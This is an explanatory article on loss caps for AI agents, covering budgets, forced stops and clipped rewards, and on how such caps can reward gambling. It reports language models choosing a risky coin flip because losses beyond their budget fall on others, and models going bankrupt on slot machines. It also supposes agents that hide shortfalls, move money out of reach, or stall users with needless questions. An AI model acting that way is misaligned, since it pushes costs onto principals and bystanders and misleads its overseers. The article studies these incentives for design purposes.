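# Capping an AI agent's losses: how budgets, forced stops and clipped objectives change its incentives

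## What a loss cap is and where it can sit

A loss cap is a rule that limits the loss an AI agent can cause, or the loss that counts against the agent. Examples include a $500 daily spending limit on a purchasing agent, a trading firm's rule that shuts a program down once it has lost a fixed sum, and a training score that never falls below −1. Engineers often build the cap as a wrapper, which is code around the agent that limits what it can do or lose without altering the agent itself. A cap is meant to protect against large losses, but it also removes the worst outcomes the agent faces, and this can change which actions best serve its objective. Whether it does depends on what the cap limits and whether the agent's choices respond to it.

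### Basic vocabulary

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards an objective. One example is a language model that searches the web, runs code and places orders. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually expressed as probabilities. A reward is a number the designer assigns to an outcome to rate how good it is. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

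An episode is one complete run. It can end when the agent finishes the task, when time runs out, or with a forced stop, which happens when the agent has spent its budget or reached its loss limit. The horizon is the number of future decisions the agent takes into account.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that wins or loses $10 with equal chance has an expected value of zero. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, so its objective neither rewards nor penalises risk. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The term comes from economics, which has a large literature on agents and principals who do not bear the same losses.

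### Three things people call "capping the downside"

A budget or a forced stop limits what happens in the world. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a fixed allowance of tool calls and output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and subtracts what each step uses. Such a cap covers only the resources it counts, so an agent with a tight token limit and no spending limit can still place one ruinous order. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal budgets, which the agent's own computation uses up, from external budgets of money, time and stock, which its actions commit. Its simulated warehouse has external budgets in dollars, weeks and storage space at once.

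A forced stop that checks the balance only after each action can also let losses exceed the cap, because it cannot undo the last action. An agent with $1 left that loses $10 on a bet stops with a debt of $9. That $9 is the excess loss, the part of a loss beyond the cap, which someone other than the agent bears.

Reward clipping limits how much a loss lowers the agent's score, but it doesn't limit the loss itself. With a floor at −1, outcomes worth −3 and −300 both count as −1, and the agent can still cause either. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of cap in one training pipeline. The "Trunc" rule cuts every training run off at the budget. "Gate" lets the run continue and then gives it zero reward if it overspent, while "Gate-Neg" gives it −1 instead. Under either Gate rule,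 a run that overspends by 1% scores the same as one that spends triple its budget.

Overruns under Gate and Gate-Neg were comparatively small despite that indifference, probably because both rules also cancel the reward for success, so an agent that has overspent has nothing left to gain. A floor under the score makes gambling attractive only if the agent can still keep its gains.

Stopping an agent when its budget runs out can also cap the losses that count in its objective, even if nobody planned it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) model an agent whose rewards are added to or subtracted from a budget *b*. The budget cannot fall below zero, and the episode ends when it reaches zero, so an outcome with reward *R* counts for the agent as max(−*b*, *R*). They call this limited liability, after the legal rule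 that shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. The cap depends on the current budget, so a $90 loss counts in full for an agent with $100 but as $5 for an agent with $5.

The remaining kind of cap limits how much a single training step can change the policy. Each step uses a batch of experience to adjust the policy slightly, and some algorithms, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best known, limit the size of that adjustment. This protects against a single misleading batch, but it doesn't bound losses in the world or the score, and many small steps in one direction can still change the policy a lot. Engineers call this "clipping", the same word they use for capping rewards, but clipping an update mainly affects how fast training reaches its objective, whereas clipping a reward changes the objective itself.

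### Why a capped payoff rewards spread

Let *x* be the payoff of an action and *c* the most the agent can lose. The capped payoff is max(*x*, −*c*). With a cap of 2, a gain of 7 counts as 7, a loss of 1 as −1, and a loss of 50 as −2. The cap affects four fair coin tosses as follows.

| Bet (equal chances) | Mean without a cap | Outcomes with losses capped at 2 | Mean with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
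| +1 or −1 | 0 | +1 or −1 | 0 |
| +5 or −5 | 0 | +5 or −2 | 1.5 |
| +10 or −10 | 0 | +10 or −2 | 4 |
| +20 or −20 | 0 | +20 or −2 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the capped mean will take the largest bet on offer. For a fair coin toss to win or lose *s*, with losses capped at a smaller amount *c*, the capped mean is (*s* − *c*)/2, which grows without limit as *s* grows.

This holds in general because max(*x*, −*c*) is a convex function. Its graph is flat until *x* reaches −*c* and then climbs, so a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Spreading the outcomes further apart around the same mean can therefore raise the capped mean but never lower it.

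A rearrangement shows where the extra value comes from:

max(*x*, −*c*) = *x* + max(0, −*c* − *x*)

The last term is the excess loss, so the average capped payoff equals the average true payoff plus the average excess loss. In the bet of plus or minus 10, the excess loss is 8 half of the time, or 4 on average, which is the profit the agent appears to make. The cap creates no value, and whoever bears the rest of the loss pays for that profit.

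The same arithmetic can make an agent prefer a bet that is worse on average. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an AI assistant can ask the user for more detail, for a certain reward of 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. Or it can give an extreme answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5. The moderate answer has the highest mean. But if one round remains and the assistant's budget is 10, no loss counts for more than 10, so the moderate answer is worth 8 and the extreme one 9. The assistant then picks the extreme answer, despite its one-in-twenty chance of a −100 outcome, because both answers earn the same when they succeed, both failures now count the same, and the extreme answer fails less often.

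Economists have studied this problem in companies. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, ask why no large firm is funded by a tiny investment from its owner and a vast amount of debt. They argue that nobody would lend $100 million to an owner who had put in $10,000, because that owner would do best with long shots, taking most of the gains if they succeeded and leaving the lenders with most of the losses if they failed. The paper compares this to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own at risk. It also shows that the owner can gain by switching to a riskier project even if the switch lowers the value of the whole firm. The owner's gain is the fall in the value of the debt minus the fall in the value of the firm. If the debt loses 30 in value and the firm loses 10, the owner gains 20.

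Their argument draws on the theory of options. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price. Its holder gains if the asset rises above that price and otherwise loses no more than the cost of the option. Merton (1973) applied option pricing to a firm's debts in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, a working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974. In an interview with Mitchell (2004), in *Model Mind*, Merton explains that the payoff to the shareholders of an indebted firm has the same shape as that of a call option on the firm's assets. On this view, a risky loan is a safe loan minus a guarantee, because the lender has in effect insured the borrower's assets against a shortfall.

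A capped agent is likewise in the position of someone who has paid *c* for a call option on the outcome, because max(*x*, −*c*) = max(*x* + *c*, 0) − *c*. Whoever bears the losses beyond *c* is guaranteeing the agent against them. Lenders who foresee this kind of risk can charge for it, and in Jensen and Meckling's account the owner then bears that charge. A principal who caps an AI agent's losses usually has no comparable way to charge for the risk.

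Under a cap, extra risk raises a bet's value only when it pushes more loss past the cap, so the bet of plus or minus 1 in the table gains nothing. A bet with higher variance, the usual measure of spread, can therefore gain less from a cap than one with lower variance. For example, a bet that loses 2 with probability 0.9 and wins 18 with probability 0.1 has four times the variance of a coin toss for plus or minus 3. With losses capped at 2, though, the first bet is worth 0 and the coin toss is worth 0.5. Rasmusen (2007) shows a similar result for options. A riskier asset makes options more valuable at some strike prices, but it does so at every strike price only if it is riskier in a stricter sense.

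A further objection is that the option on a riskier stock need not have the higher market price. *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, a reply to Merton's early work on option pricing, gives an example. Investors may care less about a payoff that arrives when they are already rich, as Rasmusen also notes. The objection hardly applies to an agent that maximises plain expected reward, because that agent weights every unit of reward equally.

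### When a cap changes incentives and when it changes only outcomes

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises the capped payoff. A real agent does so only if the cap shaped it through training or selection, or if it knows about the cap and reasons about it. Otherwise the cap changes outcomes but not incentives. For example, a card limit blocks a payment even if the buyer doesn't know about the limit, but it doesn't change how that buyer shops.

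Even an agent trained under a cap may not adapt to it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies how learning algorithms respond when a supervisor or a constraint overrides the agent's chosen actions. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest observed reward adapt to the override, and may learn to get around it. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will act freely afterwards, converges on the policy it would have learned without the override. But if the designer sets up the problem so that the intervention appears in the training data as part of how the environment responds, Q-learning takes account of it too. A forced stop that ends the episode with no further reward seems to be this kind of intervention.

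A cap can affect which agent a developer selects even if the agents haven't learned from it and don't know about it. Suppose a developer tests several finished agents, each of which always places one of the bets in the table, and keeps the agent with the highest average capped score. The developer will keep the one that bets 20.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing its budget is enough to make an agent keep to it. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps and no further training, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Further training on task success alone, with the same budget messages,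 still left compliance weak. Training that penalised overspending changed how the agents worked. Under three of the penalised objectives, agents made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever the budget.

A more capable model may need only to see its remaining budget to respond to a cap. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents shown a running display of the remaining budget chose different strategies when it was high and when it was low. In its case studies with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent without the display used up its whole budget on brute-force searches and failed. A system can also respond to the cap without the model learning anything new. Li and colleagues wrap a search procedure around a language model, and the procedure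 favours the most promising lines of enquiry more strongly as the budget shrinks.

An agent can also know its limit without knowing how close it is to reaching it. Lin and colleagues asked five leading models, partway through a task, how much more they would need to finish. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all twenty pairings of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. An agent that misjudges its position this badly will respond to a cap late or at the wrong moment.

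All of these experiments concern thrift. The most direct evidence on gambling is a small trial by Jarne Ornia and colleagues. They offered language models a game that starts with a budget of $1 and ends if the money runs out. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. With three rounds to play and room to reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 all chose the golden coin. The explanation from o3 was the limited-liability argument that a loss cannot take the balance below zero. When the researchers told the same models to reason as little as possible, they chose the silver coin, as did two models without built-in reasoning.

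With ten rounds to play, where an early exit forfeits more future income, every model chose silver. This is weaker evidence of calculation than it seems, because Gemini's written working for the longer game counts the full $10 loss in the final round and so leaves out the cap. The trial used a handful of prompts, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues claim no statistical weight for it. It does show that a model can work out the value of a cap from one sentence in a prompt, without training under that cap. The models date from early 2025 and their successors reason better, so a principal who tells a current agent its loss limit should expect the agent to be able to do the same calculation.

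## Predicting how a cap changes the agent's risk-taking

A forced stop encourages an agent to gamble by limiting its losses, but also discourages it by cutting off what it would have earned afterwards. The net effect depends mainly on the remaining budget and the number of decisions left, and in simple cases a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict it.

### The survival model

In the limited-liability model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an agent starts with a budget *b* and makes at most *T* decisions. An action with reward *R* changes the budget to

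*b*′ = *b* + max(−*b*, *R*)

The agent knows the odds of each action's outcomes and maximises the expected sum of its capped rewards. It has no built-in preference for or against risk, so any boldness or caution comes from the budget rule and the forced stop at zero.

For this agent, the value of an action is

E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ P(*b*′) *v*(*b*′)

Here E is the expected value, P(*b*′) is the probability that the action leaves a budget of *b*′, and *v*(*b*′) is the continuation value, which is what the agent expects to gain from later decisions. The sum covers only budgets above zero, because a stopped agent gains nothing further.

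The expected capped reward is the limited-liability term. It favours gambles whose losses can exceed the budget, because the capped reward is a convex function of the true reward. The sum is the survival term, and it favours caution, because an action that risks ruin also risks losing the continuation value. At the last decision the survival term is zero, so only limited liability matters. When many profitable decisions remain, the survival term usually dominates.

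### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

The theorems concern three ways of choosing. A risk-neutral agent takes the action with the highest true mean, as it would without a cap. A cautious agent takes the action most likely to avoid ruin, either at the next step or over the whole run. A risk-seeking agent scores each action by multiplying the probability of a good outcome by the average gain in good outcomes, ignoring the size of the losses. All three agents can choose the same action.

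Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that at every point in the run, a large enough budget makes the agent risk-neutral, and that the budget needed falls as the end approaches. The largest possible loss per decision multiplied by the number of decisions left is always enough. If the agent can lose at most $10 per decision and has three decisions left, a $30 budget covers every possible loss, so the cap doesn't affect its choices. A much smaller budget may also make the agent risk-neutral.

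Caution needs an action that is clearly safer than the others when the budget is low. Let *β* be that action's advantage in the probability of surviving the next step. The agent is sure to choose it if

*β* ≥ (*ε* + *v*max − *v*min) / *v*max

where *ε* is the immediate capped reward the agent gives up by playing safe, and *v*max and *v*min are the highest and lowest continuation values across the budgets with which it could survive. Each extra decision adds to *v*max, but the gap between *v*max and *v*min need not grow as fast. Over a long horizon, even a small advantage in safety can therefore be enough.

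A related theorem covers survival to the end of the run. An agent that is ruined loses exactly its starting budget, whatever happened earlier. Suppose the budget is $50 and a safe action makes survival 10 percentage points more likely than a riskier one does. The safe action saves $5 on average, so the agent prefers it if the riskier action's extra gains in surviving runs add no more than $5 to the average.

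Gambling is the agent's best choice when its budget is small and few decisions remain. The theorem applies to budgets so small that any loss would end the run. The agent gambles if the risk-seeking action's advantage, counting only good outcomes, covers both the budget and the value of continuing the run. At the last decision, continuing has no value, so the advantage only has to cover the budget.

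| | Few decisions left | Many decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| **Small budget** (one loss can end the run) | Gambles, because losses beyond the budget don't count | Plays safe, even if the safe action has a lower mean |
| **Large budget** (the agent can absorb several losses) | Takes the action with the highest true mean | Also takes the highest true mean, but may need a larger budget before it does |

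The table gives tendencies. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent can gamble or play safe even when none of them holds.

How many decisions count as "many" depends on how often the gamble ends the run. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' AI assistant example, the extreme answer ends the conversation one time in twenty. An assistant with a low budget still chooses that answer when the horizon is 100 rounds, but no longer does when the horizon is 200. Instead, it asks for more detail until it has built up enough budget to give the moderate answer. The user therefore gets several rounds of questions in place of useful answers.

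### The coin game, worked backwards

An agent stops favoring a gamble much sooner if the gamble often ends the run. In the coin game of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. Silver pays a sure $1, and gold wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Silver has the higher mean and no risk, so an agent that paid its losses in full would never choose gold.

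We solve the game by working backwards from the last round, tracking expected final wealth. With one round left and a budget *b* of up to $10, silver leaves *b* + 1. Gold leaves *b* + 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of (*b* + 10)/2. Gold is better whenever *b* is below $8. With $1, for example, gold leaves an average of $5.50, compared with $2 for silver.

With two rounds left and $1, the agent can take silver first and then gamble its $2 on gold, which is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6. If it instead takes gold first and wins, it has $11, and silver then brings it to $12. It wins half the time, so this plan is also worth 6. The two plans tie because each uses one flip of each coin.

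With three rounds left, silver leads to $2 with two rounds to go, which is worth $6.50 on average. Gold leads to $11 half of the time and is worth nothing otherwise. From $11, the best move is to flip gold again. A win brings $21, which a final silver flip raises to $22. A loss leaves $1, from which a final gold flip is worth $5.50 on average. The average of $22 and $5.50 is $13.75, which beats the $13 from two silver flips. Because the first gold flip reaches $11 only half of the time, it is worth $6.875, or $0.375 more than starting with silver.

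Repeating these steps for longer games gives the following values for an agent with $1.

| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 | Gold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 | Gold |
| 4 | 7.25 | 7.25 | Tie |
| 5 | 7.625 | 7.719 | Gold |
| 6 | 8.063 | 8.063 | Tie |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Tie |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | Silver |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | Silver |

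Gold is never strictly better after five rounds, and silver is strictly better from nine rounds on. At eight rounds with $1 at stake, gold has a capped mean of (10 − 1)/2 = $4.50, which is $3.50 more than silver pays. But gold also ends the game half of the time, forgoing the $7 from the seven remaining rounds. This expected loss of $3.50 exactly cancels gold's advantage. With a ninth round, the expected loss rises to $4, so silver is better.

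The general condition for caution gives the same switching point. Silver's survival advantage of 0.5 is just above the 0.49 required with nine rounds to play, but below the 0.55 required with eight.

In the three-round game, the best plan for the capped agent ends in ruin 62.5% of the time, leaving a $9 debt that someone else must pay. Counting those debts lowers the plan's average final wealth from $6.875 to $1.25, which is less than the $4 that three silver flips would have guaranteed.

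An agent that starts cautiously may still gamble later. In a 12-round game, the best plan is to take silver ten times, which brings the budget to $11, and then gamble with two rounds left. This plan has an expected final wealth of $13.75, compared with $13 for taking silver every round. Late gambling beats taking silver throughout in games of 12 to 15 rounds. In longer games, the agent has saved too much by the end for the cap to make gambling worthwhile.

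More money can also make the agent bolder. With two rounds left, an agent with $9 plays safe, because a loss would end the game. An agent with $11 gambles, because a loss would leave it with $1 and one more chance to gamble with almost nothing at stake. Someone relying only on the budget-and-horizon table would miss both patterns, so it is safer to run the backward calculation for every budget and number of rounds. This takes little computation when the odds are known. The model is limited because the odds are seldom known, and because it assumes a single resource and an agent that calculates perfectly.

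### Gambling to delay ruin

An agent can also gamble near its limit when it bears every loss in full. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent whose position is a number. Reaching zero (ruin) ends the run and brings a penalty. The agent chooses between a safe move of fixed size and a risky move that either wins or loses. It is risk-neutral but discounts the future, so a reward or penalty counts for slightly less if it comes one step later (5% less in the examples below).

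Chen solved 495 versions of this problem numerically. When prospects are good, both moves improve the agent's position on average and the risky one improves it more, but the best policy still plays safe near ruin. In one example, the safe move gains 1, while the risky move gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for a mean of 5.1. The agent plays safe in the 30 positions nearest ruin, giving up 4.1 per step on average. Further away, where it can survive a loss, it takes the risky move. The survival term explains the caution near ruin, because a ruined agent loses all its later gains.

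When both moves lose on average but the safe one loses less, the agent gambles near ruin. It did so in all 69 such cases. In the worked example, the safe move loses 16, while the risky move gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for a mean loss of 18. The penalty for ruin is 100,000. The agent gambles in the 16 positions nearest ruin, which are exactly those where the safe move would ruin it immediately.

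The agent gambles because ruin is eventually certain under any policy, and discounting makes a later penalty count for less than an earlier one. From position 10, the safe move is worth about −95,000 and the risky move about −87,000, because a win delays the penalty by at least a few steps. If the penalty were zero, the safe move would be better, since delay would only bring further losses. Limited liability plays no part in this, because a loss of 50 counts as 50 even if the agent is only 10 away from ruin, and the penalty is added to it.

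When a capped agent starts to gamble near its limit, it matters whether it is exploiting its limited liability or trying to delay ruin. A heavier penalty for ruin, if the agent really bears it, makes limited-liability gambling less attractive but makes gambling for delay more attractive, because the agent gains more by postponing a larger penalty. An agent could have reason to gamble for delay if it pays its own running costs from a budget that it cannot replenish fast enough.

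The two regimes also show why an agent's caution in good times is a poor guide to its behaviour in bad ones. Even far from ruin, where the agent in the growth example takes the risky move, the drop in value from a loss is about 2.23 times the rise from a win. An observer could easily mistake this for a built-in dislike of losses. Chen derives the ratio from the structure of the problem. For a risky move that wins or loses equal amounts, with win probability *p* and discount factor *δ*, the ratio is 1/*z*, where *z* is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

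*δ*[*pz* + (1 − *p*)/*z*] = 1

With *δ* = 0.95, the ratio is 1.55 at *p* = 0.55, 2.14 at *p* = 0.65 and 4.34 at *p* = 0.80. The agent has no loss aversion that would carry over to a declining environment, where the same objective leads it to gamble.

An agent can learn this behaviour without knowing the odds. Chen trained a Q-learning agent for 500,000 episodes on one growth problem and one decline problem. Its estimated values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 and 1.00, and it learned both the safe zone in growth and the gambling zone in decline. The training conditions were favourable, though, because episodes started from random positions and half of the moves were exploratory, so the agent saw the region near ruin far more often than most deployed agents would. The model also has only two actions and one measure of position. Adding random noise to the moves, up to half the size of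 a risky loss, did not change the pattern.

### What language models do

In the small, qualitative trial by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, only the reasoning models switched their first move from gold in three-round games to silver in ten-round games. Those choices are the best ones for a capped agent.

The models' written answers support the theory less consistently than their choices do. Gemini and o3 both calculated the correct values for the three-round game, 6.875 and 6.5. Claude didn't calculate these values. It wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9 and justified the gamble by the larger bankroll a win would bring. Gemini left the cap out of its ten-round calculation, so it valued the gain from gold at 4.5. With the cap, the gain is 9, only just below silver's 10.

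The prompt may also have affected the result. It said that the game stops when the money runs out, but not whether the models would still owe the unpaid $9. Silver would have been the right choice for a model that counted the debt as a loss. A better test would specify who pays the debt and exclude games of two, four, six, seven or eight rounds, where both first moves are equally good.

Several larger studies have since tested language models on risky choices, and they show which models come close to behaving like the theory's calculating agent. None repeats the coin game at scale, because none combines a stated number of remaining rounds with losses that can exceed the budget.

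The split between reasoning models and others is well supported in one-off choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with a hypothetical player that always maximises expected payoff. Among leading models, the correlation with that player's choices was at least 0.86 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational models. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. The study used only three basic pairs of bets, presented in many ways.

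Newer models also tend to be closer to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 sure tokens, a cautious valuation. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the benchmark counts as exactly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose.

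A cap makes a risk-neutral agent seek risk, so a model's risk neutrality should not be reassuring. If a model maximises expected value and counts its losses only up to its budget, the survival model predicts its choices, including the reckless ones. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent. Their bets also all had even odds, so the results don't cover rare disasters.

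Evidence from games with a risk of ruin is more mixed. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports poker experiments with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the researchers cut only one player's chips, from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini hardly changed. The researchers found no general tendency to take desperate risks when short of chips.

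This is good evidence that a small budget alone doesn't make these models reckless. It is weak evidence about limited liability, because under the usual rules of poker a player who bets all their chips can win from each opponent only as much as they put in. No one else bears any of the loss, so a player with few chips gains nothing from the cap. The models also didn't know how many hands remained, and the prompt required them to give only an action, without explanation. A survival model would not predict a desperate final bet under those conditions.

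Threats to an agent's survival can also interfere with its task when no money is involved. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes an experiment in which simulated agents were told to fetch a treasure and the attempt was dangerous. The danger changed how closely the agents followed the instruction, and some hesitated. This resembles the caution that the survival model predicts in some cases, but the behaviour varied between language models and with how the scenario was framed, so the agents may not have been calculating the risk.

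Some models gamble even when the bets lose money on average. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 to play a slot machine that returned an average of 90 cents per dollar staked. The models could stop at any time, and a player that knows these odds and maximises expected value should stop immediately. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% across the models when the stake was fixed at $10, and from 5% to 72% when the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100.

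Larger stakes explain only part of the difference. In a further test, three of the models played some games with every stake fixed at a maximum and others where they could choose any stake up to that maximum. Bankruptcy was 7 to 45 percentage points more common when they could choose. Being able to choose again after a loss was decisive, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. With a limit of $70, it went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first stake and in 85% when it could change the stake every round. Part of that gap arises because, when the stake was fixed, the model usually stopped at its first loss and in many games never bet at all.

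Neither limited liability nor the wish to delay ruin can explain these results, because the models were staking money they had and could walk away at no cost. All six models are small or old by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to newer systems. But the results show that a principal cannot rule out gambling just because the agent would not expect to profit from it. Lee and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies in every model that had them. In the coin game the same instruction could increase bankruptcies, because choosing the golden coin maximises the capped agent's expected wealth.

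## Deciding who bears the losses beyond the cap

If the principal bears the loss beyond the cap, the principal and the agent value the same gamble differently. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a principal who counts every reward in full until the run stops, including the loss that stops it. The agent counts that last loss only up to its budget, so the best action for the agent may not be the best for the principal.

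Losses beyond the cap sometimes fall on a customer, a lender or a bystander rather than on the agent's principal. *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* warns that reckless agents might create "responsibility gaps", where nobody is accountable for the harm. A principal who doesn't bear the loss has little reason to correct the agent. A remedy therefore has to put the loss on someone who can change the agent's behaviour, and make the agent take that loss into account when it chooses.

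### Why larger fines fail

Recall the AI assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left, which values a moderate answer at 8 and an extreme one at 9, although their true means are 7 and 4.5. An obvious response is to raise the penalty for the extreme answer's bad outcome, say from 100 to 10,000. The answer's true mean then falls from 4.5 to −490.5, but the assistant still values it at

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

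because it has only 10 to lose. Any penalty of 10 or more gives the same result.

Rewarding a safe alternative can work when fines do not. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a principal who can adjust the reward for each outcome but cannot see which action the agent took. They prove that the principal can rule out a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that risks it. The principal adds a bonus to the outcomes of the safe action. The agent cannot earn that bonus by taking the dangerous action, so a large enough bonus always makes the safe action more attractive.

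In the example, an extreme answer leaves the user either satisfied or very dissatisfied, while asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user therefore makes the assistant ask for detail. A bonus for satisfied users would instead encourage the extreme answer, because it satisfies the user 95% of the time and the moderate one only 90%.

This remedy can leave the principal worse off. Asking for detail is worth only 1 to the principal, so with a possible loss of 100, the extreme answer is still better on average. Switching to asking for detail benefits the principal only if a very dissatisfied user means a loss of more than 170.

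The one-round case suggests that the principal could rule out the very dissatisfied outcome at low budgets even if the assistant could not ask for detail, contrary to what Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude. Suppose the principal adds a bonus of 41 to every outcome except the very dissatisfied one. This gives the assistant something to lose, because it always gets the bonus with the moderate answer but only 95% of the time with the extreme one. It therefore values the moderate answer at 48 and the extreme answer at 47.95, and chooses the moderate one.

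### Collateral and insurance

A larger budget has the same effect more directly, because it serves as collateral for the agent's losses. The values in the one-round example change with the budget as follows.

| Budget | Moderate answer | Extreme answer | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 | Extreme |
| 20 | 7 | 8.5 | Extreme |
| 50 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 60 | 7 | 6.5 | Moderate |
| 100 | 7 | 4.5 | Moderate |

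The assistant switches to the moderate answer once its budget passes 50, even though the worst loss is 100. Collateral only has to outweigh what the agent gains by taking the risk, so it can be smaller than the whole loss. Before counting losses from failures, the extreme answer earns 9.5 on average, 2.5 more than the moderate answer. It fails one time in twenty, so the required collateral is 2.5 / 0.05 = 50. The required collateral would still be 50 if the fine were raised to 10,000.

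By the same formula, collateral is weakest against rare disasters, which require the most of it and are often the reason for having a cap. If the extreme answer failed only once in a hundred times but lost 1,000 when it did, its true mean would be −0.1, yet the assistant would need a budget of more than 290 before it chose the moderate answer.

An agent may also prefer to have less at stake. With one round left, the assistant expects to gain 9 if its budget is 10, but only 7 if its budget is 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a larger budget never raises the expected gain at the last decision. An agent would therefore have a reason to move money out of reach if it could still use it later, much as some firms keep valuable assets in a separate company. So collateral works best when someone other than the agent holds it.

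Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they have caused. Suppose an accident would do $1 million of damage, and a $5,000 precaution would make it one percentage point less likely. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $10,000 of harm on average. But a firm with only $100,000 in assets would save itself just $1,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. As with the assistant, raising the damages makes no difference to a firm that already cannot pay them.

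One legal response is to require anyone who takes part in a risky activity to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve both the decision to take part and the effort to reduce risk. But they can also exclude parties with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. A principal who demands full collateral from every agent would likewise rule out many useful tasks, because they carry a small risk of a loss larger than any sensible budget.

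Insurance ties up less money, but Shavell finds that it improves incentives only when the insurer can see how much care the insured party takes. In the assistant example, suppose an insurer covers every loss in full and charges the average loss in advance, which is 2 for a moderate answer and 5 for an extreme one. The assistant then keeps 9 − 2 = 7 for the moderate answer or 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 for the extreme one. These are the true means, so it chooses the moderate answer even with a budget of only 10. If the insurer cannot tell the answers apart and charges the same for both, the assistant compares 9 with 9.5 and chooses the extreme one. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need to see what an agent is about to do and know the odds well enough to set the premium.

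### Bankers with and without personal liability

Nineteenth-century banking provides evidence that liability changes behaviour. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Bankers who had married earlier remained as liable as before, so the researchers could compare banks in the same region and period whose managers had different amounts to lose.

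Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. When the Long Depression came in 1873, their capital and deposits shrank by more than those of the other banks. The gap was widest where the law had cut a banker's liability the most. Bankers who married after the law may have differed in age or temperament, but that alone would not obviously explain this pattern.

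The same banks were slower to recognise their losses, so limited liability seems to have affected what managers reported as well as the risks they took. An agent with little to lose might also have reason to hide a shortfall while it gambles to recover the loss, so a principal who relies on the agent's own reports may learn of the problem late.

These were people with families and reputations, so we can infer little about software from the size of the effect. But their incentive is the same as in the survival model. Adding personal liability is also harder with an AI agent, which usually owns nothing that a principal could seize.

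### Lengthening the horizon

Expected future income can substitute for collateral. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra decisions an agent must have ahead of it to prefer a safer action is roughly proportional to the value of its current position, divided by how much the safer action improves its chance of surviving the next step. If the action is only slightly safer, the agent needs a very long horizon to prefer it.

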